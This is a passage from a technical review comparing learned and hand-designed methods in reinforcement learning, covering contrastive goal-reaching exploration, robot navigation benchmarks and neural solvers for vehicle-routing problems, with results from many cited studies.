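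Once the agent reaches the goal, the process reverses. The goal is now a positive example for the states that came before it, so their representations move towards the goal's. This creates a path of states with goal-like representations from the start to the goal. The agent follows this path from then on, so it stops exploring without being told when to.

Several experiments support this account:

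- Researchers gave some states in the top-right room of a four-room maze the same representation as the goal. The agent visited that room much more often, and made detours to it even on trips that ended at the real goal.
- They moved the agent's starting point close to the goal partway through training. It went to the nearest region that resembled the goal, although it could have reached the goal itself by a shorter path.
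- They had the agent gather experience by pursuing goals from all over the maze. States that it visited often no longer lost their resemblance to the goal, and it explored poorly.

The last result suggests why a range of human-chosen goals did worse in the earlier experiments. The second result shows a weakness, since the agent pursues whatever looks like the goal and can ignore the real one nearby. This also explains why the agent stayed out of the room whose states had representations opposite to the goal's.

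To test whether this exploration depends on neural networks, the researchers built an agent without one. It had to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The agent used a table that stored a separate list of numbers for each arrangement of the disks, and the same contrastive rule updated the lists. It still explored effectively, so neural networks are not the cause of the exploration. Until it first solved the puzzle, the agent most often visited the arrangements that least resembled the goal, and after that it favored the ones closest to the goal.

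The researchers then replaced the lists with a plain table of similarity scores, one for each pair of arrangements, and the agent needed about 100 times as much experience. Updating one arrangement's list changes how it compares with all the others, whereas updating the table changes only the scores involved. The short lists therefore seem to be essential. Similarly, Liu and colleagues had found that exploration broke down when they replaced the two separate networks with a single one that took in the state, action and goal together.

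The puzzle was easier than the robot tasks in that the agent already knew what each move would do. Networks may still make exploration faster, since when one state comes to resemble the goal less, similar states do too. The researchers have no guarantee of how much experience the method needs. In the worst case, the agent would have to search every state before finding the goal, though they did not see this in practice.

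*Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of representations without any goal. Its agent earned a reward for actions whose later consequences the representations predicted badly. In mazes, object manipulation and a survival game, the agent covered more of its surroundings than agents with earlier exploration methods. Like the single-goal agent, it did much worse when one combined network replaced the two separate ones. Contrastive representations can evidently drive exploration by themselves, but without a goal the agent has no set point at which to stop exploring.

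### Deeper networks

If the agent's representations guide its exploration, better representations should help it explore further. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained contrastive agents with networks of up to 1,024 layers, while most reinforcement learning uses 2 to 5. Their agents practised on a range of goals instead of a single one, without demonstrations or dense rewards. The table gives the number of steps out of 1,000 that an agent spent near its goal on six of the ten tasks. The "ant" is a simulated four-legged robot.

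| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, hardest maze | 215 | 387 | 1.8 times |
| Arm, easy pushing | 308 | 762 | 2.5 times |
| Arm, moving objects between bins | 38 | 219 | 5.7 times |
| Humanoid, no maze | 12.6 | 649 | 52 times |
| Ant, U5 maze | 0.97 | 61 | 63 times |
| Humanoid, big maze | 0.06 | 59 | 1,051 times |

Wang and colleagues report gains of 2 to 50 times. The largest ratios are the least informative, because they come from tasks on which the shallow network hardly ever succeeded. In the big maze, the humanoid spent only 6% of its time near the goal even with the deep network. The humanoid task without a maze is a better example, because the deep network took the humanoid from almost never being at its target to spending most of the episode there.

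Performance often jumped at a particular network depth instead of rising steadily. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself at the target, and with 16 it walked there upright. With 256, it learned to vault over a wall in its way.

One reason for the improvement is that deep networks learned the layout of a maze. In a maze where the ant has to start by moving away from its goal, the 4-layer network gave high scores to places close to the goal in a straight line, even with a wall in between. It had learned the same misleading measure that a designer uses when rewarding the dock robot for straight-line progress. The 64-layer network gave high scores along the route around the wall.

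Deep networks also gathered better experience. Wang and colleagues had one agent do all the exploring while two others, one deep and one shallow, learned only from its data. When the explorer was deep, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one. When the explorer was shallow, both did badly, so a larger network couldn't make up for places the explorer had never visited.

This fits Sutton's argument that general methods improve with more computation, but with several limits:

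- Three widely used algorithms that learn from rewards gained nothing from going beyond 4 layers, and sometimes got worse.
- Contrastive learning itself gained little or nothing when the agent learned from a fixed set of recordings. In two of three such tests, success fell sharply as the network got deeper.
- A standard algorithm with a small network was not beaten in two of the humanoid mazes.
- In one humanoid maze, training took about 3 hours with 4 layers and 134 hours with 1,024. Training also became unstable at that depth, so the researchers kept the policy's network at 512 layers.

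An agent that takes longer to train can still reach good results sooner. On 7 of the 10 tasks, the 64-layer agents surpassed the final performance of the strongest competing method in less time than that method took to train.

### Replications and failures in 2026

Later work confirms that contrastive agents can learn difficult tasks without a dense reward, but also finds tasks on which they fail. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues found that even 64-layer versions struggled when the goal was many steps away. They attribute this partly to the contrastive test, which spreads representations out evenly and so pushes apart states that are alike. Their method predicts at which step the agent will reach its goal, and treats a failed attempt as evidence that reaching the goal takes longer than the attempt lasted. With 32 layers, agents trained this way matched the deeper contrastive agents on manipulation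 tasks and spent two to eight times as long at the goal in long-distance walking tasks. Because this method doesn't use a dense reward either, the contrastive agents' failures count more against their algorithm than against learning from a goal alone.

In *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent should always aim for the final goal while it practises. They gave the policy the direction and distance to its target in the learned representation, instead of the target's plain coordinates. One version of the agent aimed for the final goal, and another aimed for waypoints that it chose from places it had already visited. The table shows the percentage of test episodes in which each agent reached the goal, for five of the nine tasks.

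| Task | Ordinary contrastive learning | New input, aiming for the final goal | New input, aiming for waypoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, easy pushing | 4.4 | 74.2 | 55.4 |
| Arm, pushing to distant targets | 12.5 | 54.1 | 47.4 |
| Ant, pushing a block out of the way | 45.6 | 19.5 | 42.7 |
| Ant, moving a ball | 22.6 | 21.4 | 12.9 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 0 | 0 | 8.4 |

Aiming for the final goal worked best on the arm tasks, where the agent reached it early in training. In the humanoid maze and the block-pushing task, where early successes were rare, that version failed to learn in most training runs. With waypoints, every run on all nine tasks produced an agent that sometimes succeeded. Early success can't be the whole explanation, though, because ordinary contrastive learning also aims for the final goal and scored highest of the three at pushing the block. Results also varied a lot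 between runs, and 8.4% in the humanoid maze is still poor.

These waypoints show that an agent can have subgoals that no person chose. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (Park, Son and colleagues, 2026) took this further with an agent that works out waypoints from its representations alone, which all lie on the surface of a sphere. In the simplest case, the agent draws the shortest arc from its current state to the goal and spaces waypoints evenly along it. If the state and goal are 90° apart, two waypoints would go at 30° and 60°. The full method adds a learned rotation, because getting from A to B may be harder than getting back.

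The agent also chooses how many waypoints to use based on how far away the goal seems, then heads for the furthest waypoint it expects to reach. As it gets closer to the goal, it plans again with fewer waypoints.

The agent learned to build a tower of eight cubes when it could apply forces directly to the cubes, and a tower of five when it had to use a gripper. It had no demonstrations, dense rewards or easier practice goals. On the eight-cube tower, agents with two well-known exploration bonuses never succeeded in a billion steps. Choosing the number of waypoints was essential, since agents with a fixed number made little progress on that tower. For a tower of two cubes, ordinary contrastive learning did about as well.

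Park and colleagues also repeated the single-goal test in two ant mazes, with the goal at the most distant point, and their agent succeeded most often. Of the five other methods, only ordinary contrastive learning and a method that plans over a graph of landmarks ever reached the goal. This partly replicates Liu and colleagues' result on new tasks, although Eysenbach worked on both studies.

*Learning Object Manipulation from Scratch via Contrastive Interaction* (Shen, Chuck and colleagues, 2026) provides a more independent check. On four simulated tasks with a robot arm, contrastive learning succeeded between 27% and 81% of the time, while agents with sparse rewards succeeded at most 2% of the time, even with hindsight relabelling. Contrastive learning did worst on picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. Shen and colleagues explain that an object does nothing until the robot touches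 it, and what happens during that contact determines where the object can go. Such contacts are rare in the stored experience, so training seldom uses them.

They therefore drew more of the positive training examples from moments when the robot and the object were about a certain distance apart. This raised the success rate for picking and placing from 27% to 57%. But a person had to set that distance, using knowledge of where contact was likely, so some of the improvement came from human-supplied structure.

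Shen and colleagues also tested their agents on a real air hockey robot, which had to hit a moving puck to each of 20 targets. Agents trained with sparse rewards hit none of the targets, the agent trained with ordinary contrastive learning hit 5, and the version with more examples of contact hit 12. In the matching simulation, the two contrastive agents had succeeded 48% and 50% of the time. They think the gap widened on the real table because the agent with more examples of contact struck the puck more reliably. Twenty shots are too few to measure the difference precisely.

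All the training for this test took place in simulation. Shen and colleagues write that contrastive learning needs too much experience to train on a real robot. *PRTS* (2026) reports good results on real robot arms with a contrastive objective, but its system learned from recorded robot behaviour and did not have to find goals by exploring. Neither result shows a physical robot finding a distant goal from scratch.

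### What the experiments still supply

These agents had much less guidance than most, but their designers still gave them several things that a real robot may lack.

A fast simulator matters most. Wang and colleagues trained each agent for 100 to 400 million steps, with 512 copies of the environment running at once. At one step per second, a single dock robot would need more than three years to take 100 million steps.

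The simulator also puts everything back after each attempt. In the peg task, it did this nearly 16,000 times before the first success. A real robot would need a person or another machine to retrieve the peg from wherever it landed. In the task with the doors, a reset erases the agent's progress, but it also frees the agent from situations it can't get out of.

The agents' observations were compact as well. The ant received 29 numbers and the humanoid 268, including positions and speeds, so neither had to infer its position from camera images. Park and colleagues say they have not tested learning from images. The air-hockey robot used a camera, but a separate system located the puck and converted its position into the coordinates used in simulation.

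Designers also chose which of these numbers define the goal. In Swaminathan and colleagues' navigation tasks, only the robot's position counts, so it may arrive in any posture. In the pushing tasks, only the object's position counts. Because of this choice, the agent doesn't have to learn which parts of the world matter.

Finally, the agent needs an example of the goal, and the goal has to be reachable. When Liu and colleagues gave an agent an impossible goal in a maze, the agent seemed to head towards it, got stuck and left much of the maze unexplored. A designer can easily provide an example of a peg in a hole by placing the peg there and recording the result. Providing one is harder for a dock in a building the robot has never entered. The dock's coordinates would have to come from a floor plan or from someone who had been there, and a photograph would require the robot to learn from images.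 Liu and colleagues also trained and tested their agents in the same place. The agents had thousands of attempts to learn one maze, whereas a robot new to a building has to find the dock on its first attempt.

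## Learned policies against maps and planners in robot navigation

A robot that has to find its dock on the first attempt needs a policy that works in buildings it has never seen. For decades, engineers have programmed robots to map an unfamiliar building and plan a route through it. Researchers can now also train a single network to steer a robot from camera images, without a map or a planner. In navigation, they can therefore directly compare learning with a method that already works well without it.

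### Three ways to build a navigator

The classical pipeline divides navigation into four jobs. Mishkin, Dosovitskiy and Koltun (2019), in *Benchmarking Classic and Learned Navigation in Complex 3D Environments*, built a typical version for a simulated robot:

1. Locate: the robot tracks distinctive points from one camera image to the next, and works out where it is and which way it faces.
2. Map: it converts its depth readings into a floor plan made of 10 cm squares, and marks a square as blocked if enough of the readings fall there.
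3. Plan: a search algorithm finds the shortest path to the goal that avoids the blocked squares. It treats squares the robot hasn't seen as free, and updates the path whenever the map changes.
4. Control: the robot turns towards a point a little further along the path and drives forward.

This robot needs no training, but someone has to tune its settings. If it met the stacked furniture in the corridor, it would mark those squares on its map as blocked and plan a new path through the side passage.

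A modular system keeps the division into parts but trains some of them, such as the one that recognises objects or the one that decides where to search. An end-to-end policy is a single network that chooses the robot's movements from the sensor readings and the goal. *F2A-ObjectNav* (2026) points out that these categories overlap. For example, a designer can build a map-like memory into an otherwise end-to-end network.

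Researchers mostly use two tasks to compare these designs. In one, the robot receives coordinates relative to its starting point, such as 5 metres north and 10 metres east. In the other, it receives the name of an object, such as "toilet", and has to search for one.

### Measuring success and efficiency

The success rate is the share of trips on which the robot stops close enough to its goal. It ignores how far the robot travelled, so researchers also report success weighted by path length, or SPL:

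SPL = average over all trips of S × l / max(l, p)

Here S is 1 if the robot succeeds and 0 if it fails, l is the length of the shortest path, and p is the length of the path it took. The result is between 0 and 1.

Suppose the dock robot makes three trips. On the first, the corridor is open, and the robot drives 40 metres straight to the dock and scores 1. On the second, furniture blocks the corridor, so the shortest path is 50 metres, through the side passage. The robot drives 30 metres to the furniture, 20 metres back and 40 metres round, or 90 metres in all, and scores 50/90, or 0.56. On the third trip it gets lost and scores 0. Its success rate is 67% and its SPL is 0.52.

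SPL (success weighted by path length) is a harsh measure in an unfamiliar building. The robot couldn't have known about the furniture in advance, but the detour still lowered its score for that trip by almost half.

### Reaching coordinates after 2.5 billion steps

Mishkin and colleagues compared their classical pipeline with a learned agent on the coordinate task, after training the agent for 5 million steps, equal to 5.8 days of driving. When both had a depth camera, the pipeline did much better in cluttered buildings, where the learned agent sometimes headed straight for the goal despite obstacles in the way. The learned agent did better than the pipeline with only a colour camera, and in bare corridors where the pipeline lost track of its position. Both did worse than a person steering through the same buildings.

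Classical methods kept their lead in simulation for less than a year. Manolis Savva and colleagues trained an agent for 75 million steps and found that it beat the classical methods. In *DD-PPO*, Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019) extended training to 2.5 billion steps, which would take 80 years at one step per second. They finished in less than three days by running many simulations in parallel on 64 graphics processors.

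The best agent trained by Wijmans and colleagues reached its goal on 99.7% of validation trips in buildings it had not trained in, with an SPL of 0.97. On separate test trips, it reached 98.0% success and an SPL of 0.95. Its paths were nearly as short as those of a planner with a complete map, though it had no map itself. The researchers suggest that it had learned how homes and offices are usually laid out.

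This history fits Sutton's argument in *The Bitter Lesson*. Methods with built-in structure outperformed the learned agent when the agent had little experience, but fell behind when it had 500 times as much. However, the agent also had two important kinds of help.

One was a sensor that always gave the agent its exact position and heading relative to its starting point, which did the first job in the classical pipeline. After 2.5 billion steps, an agent with this sensor and a colour camera had an SPL of 0.93, while an agent with just the camera had 0.15.

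The other was the reward. The agent received 1 for each metre by which it shortened the remaining route, lost 0.01 per step, and received a final reward of 2.5 times its SPL for the trip. The simulator measured the remaining route along the floor, around walls and furniture, using its complete model of the building, so the agent's training depended on a map even though it navigated without one. For the dock robot beside the furniture, the remaining route is 60 metres by way of the side passage. This reward would encourage it to turn back at once, whereas a reward for straight-line progress would penalize it for doing so.

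### Maps in the memory of blind agents

An agent that navigates this well without being given a map might be making its own. Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, using simulated agents that had no camera or sense of touch. Each agent received only its goal's coordinates and its own position and heading. Its memory was general-purpose, with no map-like structure built in.

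These agents reached their goals in unfamiliar houses 95.1% of the time, with an SPL of 0.63. They learned to detect collisions from forward movements that were shorter than usual, and they spent most of each trip following walls. For comparison, the researchers wrote a wall-following program and told it at every wall which way to turn. It always reached the goal but took longer paths, with an SPL of 0.46.

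Memory was essential. Agents without any almost never succeeded, and performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of travel. To find out whether this memory contained a map, Wijmans and colleagues carried out a decoding experiment:

1. A trained agent travelled to its goal in an unfamiliar house, and the researchers saved the contents of its memory.
2. They trained a separate network to turn such memories into a floor plan showing where an agent could walk. It made predictions only for places within 2.5 metres of somewhere the agent had been. Training this network did not change the agent.
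3. They compared the predicted floor plan with the real one, dividing the area where the two overlapped by the total area that either covered.
4. They repeated the test with memories from an untrained agent.

The average score was 32.5% for trained agents and 12.5% for untrained ones. If the real and predicted floors each cover 10 square metres and overlap on 5, the score is 5/15, or 33%. The maps were rough, but the trained agents' memories clearly held information about the layout. Some of the detail came from what the decoding network itself had learned about houses. When an agent had followed one wall, for example, the network often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor.

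The researchers also copied one agent's memory into a second blind agent and had it repeat the trip. The second agent cut out detours and had an SPL of 0.85, compared with about 0.72 when it started with an empty memory. The copied memory was equally useful for the return journey, which would be surprising if it held only a list of past movements.

The blind agents therefore learned something like the map that classical designers build in. But when Wijmans and colleagues tried to decode maps from agents with depth cameras, they found no convincing evidence of any. They suspect that sighted agents find easier solutions, so the blind agents' maps may be weak evidence of how the 2019 agent found its way.

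Wijmans and colleagues also gave the blind agents some human-supplied structure by rewarding them for progress towards the goal as well as for reaching it. The experiment is good evidence that nobody has to design a map into an agent, but it didn't test whether an agent rewarded only for reaching the goal would learn to make one.

### Six real homes

Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, tested all three designs on Stretch, a small, wheeled physical robot, in six homes new to every system. The robot made 60 trips with each design. On each trip, it had to find a chair, couch, potted plant, toilet, television or bed and stop within 1 metre of it. A trip failed if the robot took more than 200 steps or collided more than 20 times.

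The classical and modular systems differed only in how they searched for the target. Both used the same pretrained network to recognise objects, so even the classical system had a learned part. Both recorded obstacles and recognisable objects on a map of 5 cm squares, and planned a path to the target as soon as it appeared on the map. Until then, the classical system headed for the nearest unexplored area, whatever the target was. The modular system used a trained network to choose where to search, based on the map and the target. On one trip to a couch, the modular system took 84 steps, while the classical system took 181 and made a detour through the kitchen.

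The end-to-end policy had a memory but no map. It chose each movement directly from camera images, depth readings and labels for the objects in view.

| Design | Success in simulation | Success in real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Modular | 81% | 90% |
| Classical | 78% | 80% |
| End-to-end | 77% | 23% |

The learned search probably helped the modular system, but 60 trips are too few to be sure. The modular system succeeded on eight trips where the classical system failed, and the reverse happened on two. The gap between the modular system and the end-to-end policy is far too large to be chance. Besides colliding, the end-to-end policy often detected the object but failed to stop beside it, or kept returning to places it had already searched.

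However, the drop from 77% to 23% compares two different policies. Before visiting all six homes, Gervet and colleagues tried four versions of the end-to-end policy on ten trips in one home:

| Version of the end-to-end policy | Success in simulation | Success in the test home |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning, with the simulator's standard camera | 77% | 0% |
| The same training, with the real robot's camera settings | 71% | 0% |
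| Real camera settings, and an object recogniser trained on real images | 61% | 10% |
| Real camera settings and recogniser, but no reinforcement learning | 48% | 30% |

The researchers chose the version without reinforcement learning for the six homes because it did best in the test home. That version's own success rate fell from 48% to 23%, still a large drop. The modular and classical systems each succeeded on nine of the ten trips in the test home.

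The chosen version had learned only by imitating 80,000 human demonstrations in the simulator. Adding reinforcement learning, with a reward only for finding the object, raised success in simulation by 13 points but reduced the number of successful trips in the test home from three to one. Gervet and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can fit a policy too closely to the simulator. That is plausible, but a difference of two trips is weak evidence.

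The study is also a poor test of training with only a goal, because the end-to-end policy used in the six homes was never trained with a reward. The only navigation policy tested there that was trained by reinforcement learning was the modular system's search network, which was rewarded for getting closer to the object.

### Why simulated images caused so much trouble

Gervet and colleagues attribute the end-to-end policy's failure to the difference between simulated and real images. Their simulator used 3D scans of homes, in which objects can be hard to recognise. They measured the difference with networks that outline and label objects, using a standard accuracy score from 0 to 1. A network trained on real images scored 0.50 on real images and 0.35 on simulated ones. A network trained on simulated images scored 0.45 on simulated images, but only 0.10 on real ones.

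An end-to-end policy has to deal with the difference between simulated and real images at every step, so its errors add up over a trip. The modular system's search network receives a map instead of images, and a square marked "couch" is the same whether the couch is real or simulated. Designers can also improve the modular system's object recogniser without retraining its search network, whereas an end-to-end policy must be retrained on the new recogniser's outputs.

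The modular system did better in real homes than in simulation because the simulator had faults that real homes don't have. Misidentified objects caused more than half of its failures in simulation but none in the homes. Five of its six failures in the homes came from the depth camera, for example when noise closed off a doorway on the map or a television screen produced a reflection. The simulator assumed perfect depth readings, so these problems did not appear in simulation.

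Researchers can narrow the gap by training on real data, but a robot that is still learning needs constant supervision in a home. They can also vary the simulator's images so widely that real images look like one more variation, but in 2022 nobody had managed this for whole houses. Gervet and colleagues preferred to train on something more abstract than images, such as a map.

Newer simulators also look more realistic. *NavGSim* (2026) builds large scenes with Gaussian splatting, a technique that turns photographs into detailed 3D scenes. It reports that a model trained with low-quality images did reasonably well in simulation, but its performance fell by 81% in the real world. *GASE* (2026) used a similar technique to copy real places. Robots trained to handle objects in these copies succeeded more than 60% of the time on real hardware, within 10% of robots trained on real examples. *GASE*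 also found that training in a copy significantly improved real-world navigation.

### End-to-end reinforcement learning on real robots

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a different method in *PoliFormer* to get an end-to-end policy to work in real buildings. They trained it entirely in simulation by reinforcement learning, without demonstrations. Their robot searched for objects using a colour camera, with no depth sensor or map.

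On the main simulated benchmark, PoliFormer succeeded on 85.5% of 200 tasks, compared with 57% for the best earlier system, SPOC, which had learned by imitating a shortest-path planner. The 85.5% was slightly high by chance, since the average over 16 repeated evaluations was 82.5%. Performance was still rising after about 700 million training steps.

Zeng and colleagues then tested the policy on two real robots in unfamiliar buildings, without any further training:

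| Robot | Trips | PoliFormer | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoBot | 15 | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| Stretch | 18 | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| Stretch, with a separate object detector | 18 | 88.9% | 83.3% |

The best rival on LoCoBot had extra training in a 3D scan of the test building, which makes PoliFormer's lead more impressive. On Stretch, where the rival was SPOC, PoliFormer's lead shrank to one trip when both policies could use an object detector, so much of its original lead may have come from recognising objects better.

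Even without demonstrations or a map, PoliFormer relied on a good deal of human-supplied structure:

- Its vision came from DINOv2, a network that other researchers had already trained on a large collection of images. Zeng and colleagues froze this network, meaning that training in the simulator could not change it. They considered this important for transfer to real robots.
- It practised in thousands of computer-generated houses: 10,000 for LoCoBot and 150,000 for Stretch. The houses for Stretch drew on about 40,000 models of objects.
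- It earned 10 for finding the object, lost 0.01 per step, and received a payment for progress.

The progress reward used straight-line distance, which misled the dock robot beside the furniture. But Zeng and colleagues rewarded the agent only when it got closer to the target than it had been before on that trip, and never penalized it for moving away. The dock robot could then turn back from the furniture without losing reward, and it couldn't earn the same reward again by returning to the same spot. This reward is sensible, but it still had to be designed by hand, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that tasks such as handling objects would need new rewards.

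PoliFormer shows that end-to-end reinforcement learning can transfer to real robots, which the 2022 results had put in doubt. It doesn't establish whether such a policy is better than a map, because its real-robot comparisons didn't include a modular system that built one. Its success rates also can't be compared with the 90% from the six homes, because the buildings, targets and rules for success were different.

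### Putting spatial memory back

According to Zeng and colleagues, PoliFormer failed mostly because of its limited memory. A robot searching a building has to remember where things are as well as what it has seen. If it sees a pit 3 metres ahead and then turns left, the pit is 3 metres to its right. A classical map updates the pit's position with simple geometry. An end-to-end policy has to learn how to do this, and common memory networks are better at remembering the order of events than at updating positions.

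*Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation* (Yang, Frivik and colleagues, 2025) changed the memory to make this conversion easier for a network to learn. Across simulated mazes, pillars, stairs and pits, replacing a standard memory called an LSTM with the new one raised the success rate from 63.5% to 78.9%. On stairs alone, the rate rose from 33.1% to 82.8%.

In a separate comparison, Yang and colleagues tested their policy, which uses the new memory, against two other designs trained by reinforcement learning. Their policy succeeded 78.3% of the time with only a forward-facing camera. A policy that received a record of its recent path and an explicit map, built from a view in every direction, succeeded 60.4% of the time. A policy that received its last four camera images succeeded 38.2% of the time.

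This result is evidence against one way of using a map, not against maps in general. The competing method's map covered only about the last 20 metres of travel, so the robot drove back and forth in a corridor 30 metres long. A planner with a map of the whole maze would not have had that problem. The competing method also used a trained policy to read its map, so the experiment didn't test the classical combination of map and planner.

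Yang and colleagues trained two policies at once and had each learn partly from the other, which discouraged both from settling on an easy but poor solution. Without this, success with the new memory fell from 78.9% to 65.7%, hardly better than with the standard memory. The robot received its main reward near the end of each attempt, apart from occasional random checks, and the reward was larger the closer it was to its goal. It was also penalized for collisions and for tilting too far.

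They then put the policy on a real robot with wheels on its legs, without further training. In an office, they blocked several passages so that the robot, much like the dock robot, had to turn back and find another way. With the new memory, the robot explored two dead ends and then reached its goal. With the standard memory, it kept going back and forth between dead ends. The robot with the new memory also found its way through a university hall, a terrace and a forest. It reached goals more than 70 metres away, although no goal in training had been more than 30 metres from the start.

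These real-world tests are demonstrations, without success rates. A separate system with a laser scanner also supplied the robot's position, so this policy, like the agents in simulation, didn't have to do the first job in the classical pipeline. Yang and colleagues expect journeys of several kilometres or hours would probably need a global map as well.

### Which approach leads in 2026

Whether learned policies or classical methods work better depends on the task. In cramped spaces where the robot knows the position of its goal, classical methods perform best on real robots. The best evidence is the BARN Challenge, a yearly contest in which robots have to get through tight obstacle courses without hitting anything. In both 2025 and 2026, every team in the physical finals used a classical approach without machine learning, although *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces*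 (2024), the report on the 2024 contest, had suggested that the field was adopting new machine-learning methods.

Only four teams competed in the 2026 finals, and nothing on their courses moved. The contest also didn't control for engineering skill, so a team with better engineers could win with a worse method. Still, none of the teams chose learning, even though they were free to use whatever they thought would work on a real robot.

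Classical planners can fail in tight spaces. *Are Learning-Based Approaches Ready for Real-World Indoor Navigation?* (2025) compared policies trained by imitation with a very simple planner that pulls the robot towards its goal and pushes it away from obstacles. The planner succeeded consistently except in a confined space, where the push from obstacles made it fail. A learned policy with a laser scanner succeeded there in 40% of attempts and collided in the rest. It did well on straight lines and corridor turns but struggled with moving obstacles. A learned policy that used only camera images did badly everywhere, perhaps because it had little training data.

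Many recent systems combine the two approaches. *APPLV* (2026) keeps a classical planner and uses a trained model to adjust the planner's settings to suit the surroundings. An earlier system that learned such adjustments by reinforcement learning substantially improved on fixed settings. *NavOL* (2026) uses a planner only during training. As the policy moves through a simulator, the planner provides the direction it should have taken at each step. The policy can then work without the planner, and nobody has to design a shaped reward. SaferPath also combines the two approaches, by correcting the paths that learned navigation models propose.

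The case for learned policies is stronger on stairs and rough ground, because it is hard to describe in advance which surfaces a legged robot can cross. Yang and colleagues report that the map-based method they compared with theirs had difficulty learning to climb stairs without a denser reward. They ran the comparison in simulation, so it doesn't establish that learned policies perform better on real robots.

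No approach has a clear lead in finding objects in homes. The modular system won the 2022 comparison, and PoliFormer has since shown that an end-to-end policy can work too, but none of these studies compares the two in the same homes. *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?* (2025) still lists poor transfer from simulation and the need for large amounts of data as major weaknesses of end-to-end methods. Learning from people remains a serious alternative. *IntentNav* (2026) trained a policy on human demonstrations and shows it guiding a wheeled, a four-legged and a humanoid robot to objects such as a printer and a potted plant.

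In larger spaces, object search mostly fails. *NavVerse* (2026) tested a system that combines a planner with a learned walking policy in simulated indoor and outdoor scenes. The system found its target on only 6.4% of trips. Giving the planner the target's exact location raised success to 27.8%. *NavVerse* attributes many of the remaining failures to narrow passages and uneven ground. When given a complete route, the robot arrived every time.

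## Learned solvers against hand-designed heuristics in vehicle routing

Planning delivery rounds avoids many of the difficulties of robot navigation. The planner starts with every address and distance, so it has no camera images to misread or unknown rooms to search. It can score any plan exactly by adding up the distances, and an agent can easily practise on millions of made-up problems. These are very good conditions for learning, but learned solvers have to compete with programs that experts have improved for decades.

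### Two routing problems and a simple rule

In the travelling salesman problem, one vehicle must visit every stop once and return to its starting point by the shortest route. The capacitated vehicle routing problem adds a depot, a demand for each customer and a limit on how much a vehicle can carry, so the planner must also decide which customers to serve on the same trip.

Checking every route is impractical for all but the smallest problems. If direction doesn't matter, a van with three customers has three possible round trips, but one with 20 customers has about 1.2 billion billion. Planners therefore rely mostly on heuristics, which are rules that find good solutions quickly but don't guarantee the best one.

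One of the simplest heuristics is to go to the nearest unvisited customer every time. Suppose a van starts at 0 on a straight road, with customers at 1, −1.5 and 4, measured in kilometres:

| Rule | Route | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest customer first | 0 → 1 → −1.5 → 4 → 0 | 1 + 2.5 + 5.5 + 4 = 13 |
| Best possible | 0 → 1 → 4 → −1.5 → 0 | 1 + 3 + 5.5 + 1.5 = 11 |

From the first customer, the customer at −1.5 is half a kilometre closer than the one at 4, but going there next makes the whole trip 2 km (18%) longer than the best route. Researchers call this percentage the gap. For large problems, the best route may be unknown, so they measure the gap from the best route anyone has found.

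The same rule can also group customers badly. Suppose each of the three has ordered one parcel and the van holds two. Under the rule, the van serves the customers at 1 and −1.5 on one trip and the customer at 4 on another, for a total of 13 km. Serving 1 and 4 on one trip and −1.5 on another would take 11 km.

### How a policy learns to plan routes

Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2018), in *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!*, trained a neural network to choose the next stop:

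1. The network takes in the coordinates of all the stops.
2. It gives each unvisited stop a probability, based on the layout and on where the route began and has got to. A mask sets the probability of visited stops to zero.
3. The agent picks stops in this way until the tour is complete. Its reward is then minus the length of the tour.
4. A frozen copy of the best network so far solves the same problem, always taking the most probable stop. The length of its tour is the baseline.
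5. If the new tour is shorter than the baseline, training makes the choices in it more likely. If it is longer, training makes them less likely.

The size of each adjustment is proportional to

(b − L) × ∇ log p(tour)

where L is the length of the new tour, b is the baseline, p is the probability the network gave to that tour, and ∇ gives the direction in which to change the network's weights to raise it. In the example, suppose the frozen copy goes to the nearest customer each time and needs 13 km. A new tour of 11 km gives b − L = 2, so its choices become more likely. Another tour of 13 km changes nothing.

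The agent gets no reward before the end, but the mask ensures that every attempt produces a complete tour, whose length can be compared with others. Even a policy that chooses at random can therefore start learning at once, without the exploration problem of a robot arm that never gets its peg into the hole.

*POMO* (Kwon, Choo et al., 2020) improved the baseline by exploiting the fact that a round trip has no fixed starting point. For a problem with 100 stops, the agent plans 100 tours, each from a different stop, and compares each with the average. If four tours are 11, 11, 13 and 13 km long, the average is 12, so training favours the first two. When solving a new problem, the agent again tries every starting stop. It can also solve eight flipped and rotated versions of the map and keep the shortest tour.

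The results below are for salesman problems with 100 randomly scattered stops.

| Training | Tours tried on each problem | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen-copy baseline | One | 3.51% |
| Shared average (POMO) | One | 1.07% |
| Shared average (POMO) | One from each stop | 0.46% |
| Shared average (POMO) | One from each stop, on eight versions of the map | 0.14% |

Kwon and colleagues describe their method as purely data-driven, with minimal human guidance. It uses symmetry, as AlphaGo Zero did with Go boards, but no advice on what makes a good route. It solved 10,000 of these problems in about a minute, compared with 25 minutes for the hand-designed program LKH-3. On vehicle routing with 100 customers, its plans were 0.32% longer than LKH-3's and took two minutes instead of 12 hours. The learned solver ran on a graphics processor and LKH-3 on ordinary processors, so the times are only roughly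 comparable. Training took up to a week, though most of the improvement came on the first day.

Kool and colleagues wanted a method for the many practical variants of the travelling salesman problem that have no good heuristic. They did not aim to beat specialised programs on the standard problem. They used the same training settings for several kinds of routing problem.

### What designers put into LKH-3 and HGS

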